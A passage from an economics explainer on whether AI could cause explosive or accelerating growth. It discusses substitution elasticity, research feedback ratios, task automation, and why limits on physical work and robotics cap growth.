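Elastic capital and fast adoption can make the boom larger and steeper, but neither can sustain it indefinitely if σ is below 1, because once output nears its ceiling, it grows only as fast as physical work does.

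If σ were above 1, and stayed there when cognitive work was hundreds of times as plentiful as it is now, economic growth would rise toward the growth rate of AI labor. It could rise further only if the larger economy also made AI labor grow faster, for example by paying for more chips. Barnett's evidence for a high σ comes from ratios close to today's, so a high σ is the weakest basis for expecting growth to accelerate without robots.

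Research could also produce explosive growth, even with σ well below 1, if new ideas made physical work productive enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask under what conditions AI that helps produce ideas could lead to a singularity. Trammell and Korinek give one such condition, which is that the ratio λ/β must be above 1. This ratio compares how much extra research speeds up discovery with how quickly ideas get harder to find.

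Korinek and colleagues put that ratio at only 0.35. At that value, the 5.7-fold rise in output would increase the research budget by the same factor, which would eventually make the stock of ideas about 84 percent larger than without AI, before counting any further feedback. Growth would then slow, settling at about 0.5 percent a year if the workforce grew 0.33 percent a year and research stayed at a constant share of output. That is lower than today's rate because the United States now spends a rising share of its output on research.

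Research could grow faster than the economy if it mainly needed computing power. If the effective amount of research doubled every year, a ratio of 0.35 implies that ideas would grow about 27 percent a year in the long run. This would be close to explosive growth even without robots, but it would be steady rather than accelerating and would last only as long as research kept doubling. Korinek and colleagues don't expect this, because they think physical tasks will remain a bottleneck in research too.

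The research also has to improve physical work. Research on software and chips could accelerate by itself, but better software does little for a nurse lifting a patient. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Much of the past benefit of automation came from shifting tasks from workers to these faster-improving machines, and physical tasks can't be shifted this way while robotics lags.

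Some models do produce accelerating growth with σ below 1 and ordinary research, but in those models machines keep taking over tasks. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) shows that the growth rate rises when the cost of automation falls steadily, because machines can do more and more of a long list of necessary tasks. If machines can't do physical work, they eventually run out of new tasks to take over, and this source of acceleration ends.

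In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) include the data that machines learn from in their growth model. Using machines generates data, which makes them better at the tasks they already do and helps them take over new ones. Data or capital alone can produce only finite growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date. This result doesn't require σ to be above 1, but it does require the economy to approach full automation. Even then, each halving of the share of tasks left to people takes longer than the one before. For physical work, the data would have to come largely from machines that act in the world, so this acceleration would need robots already good enough for firms to use.
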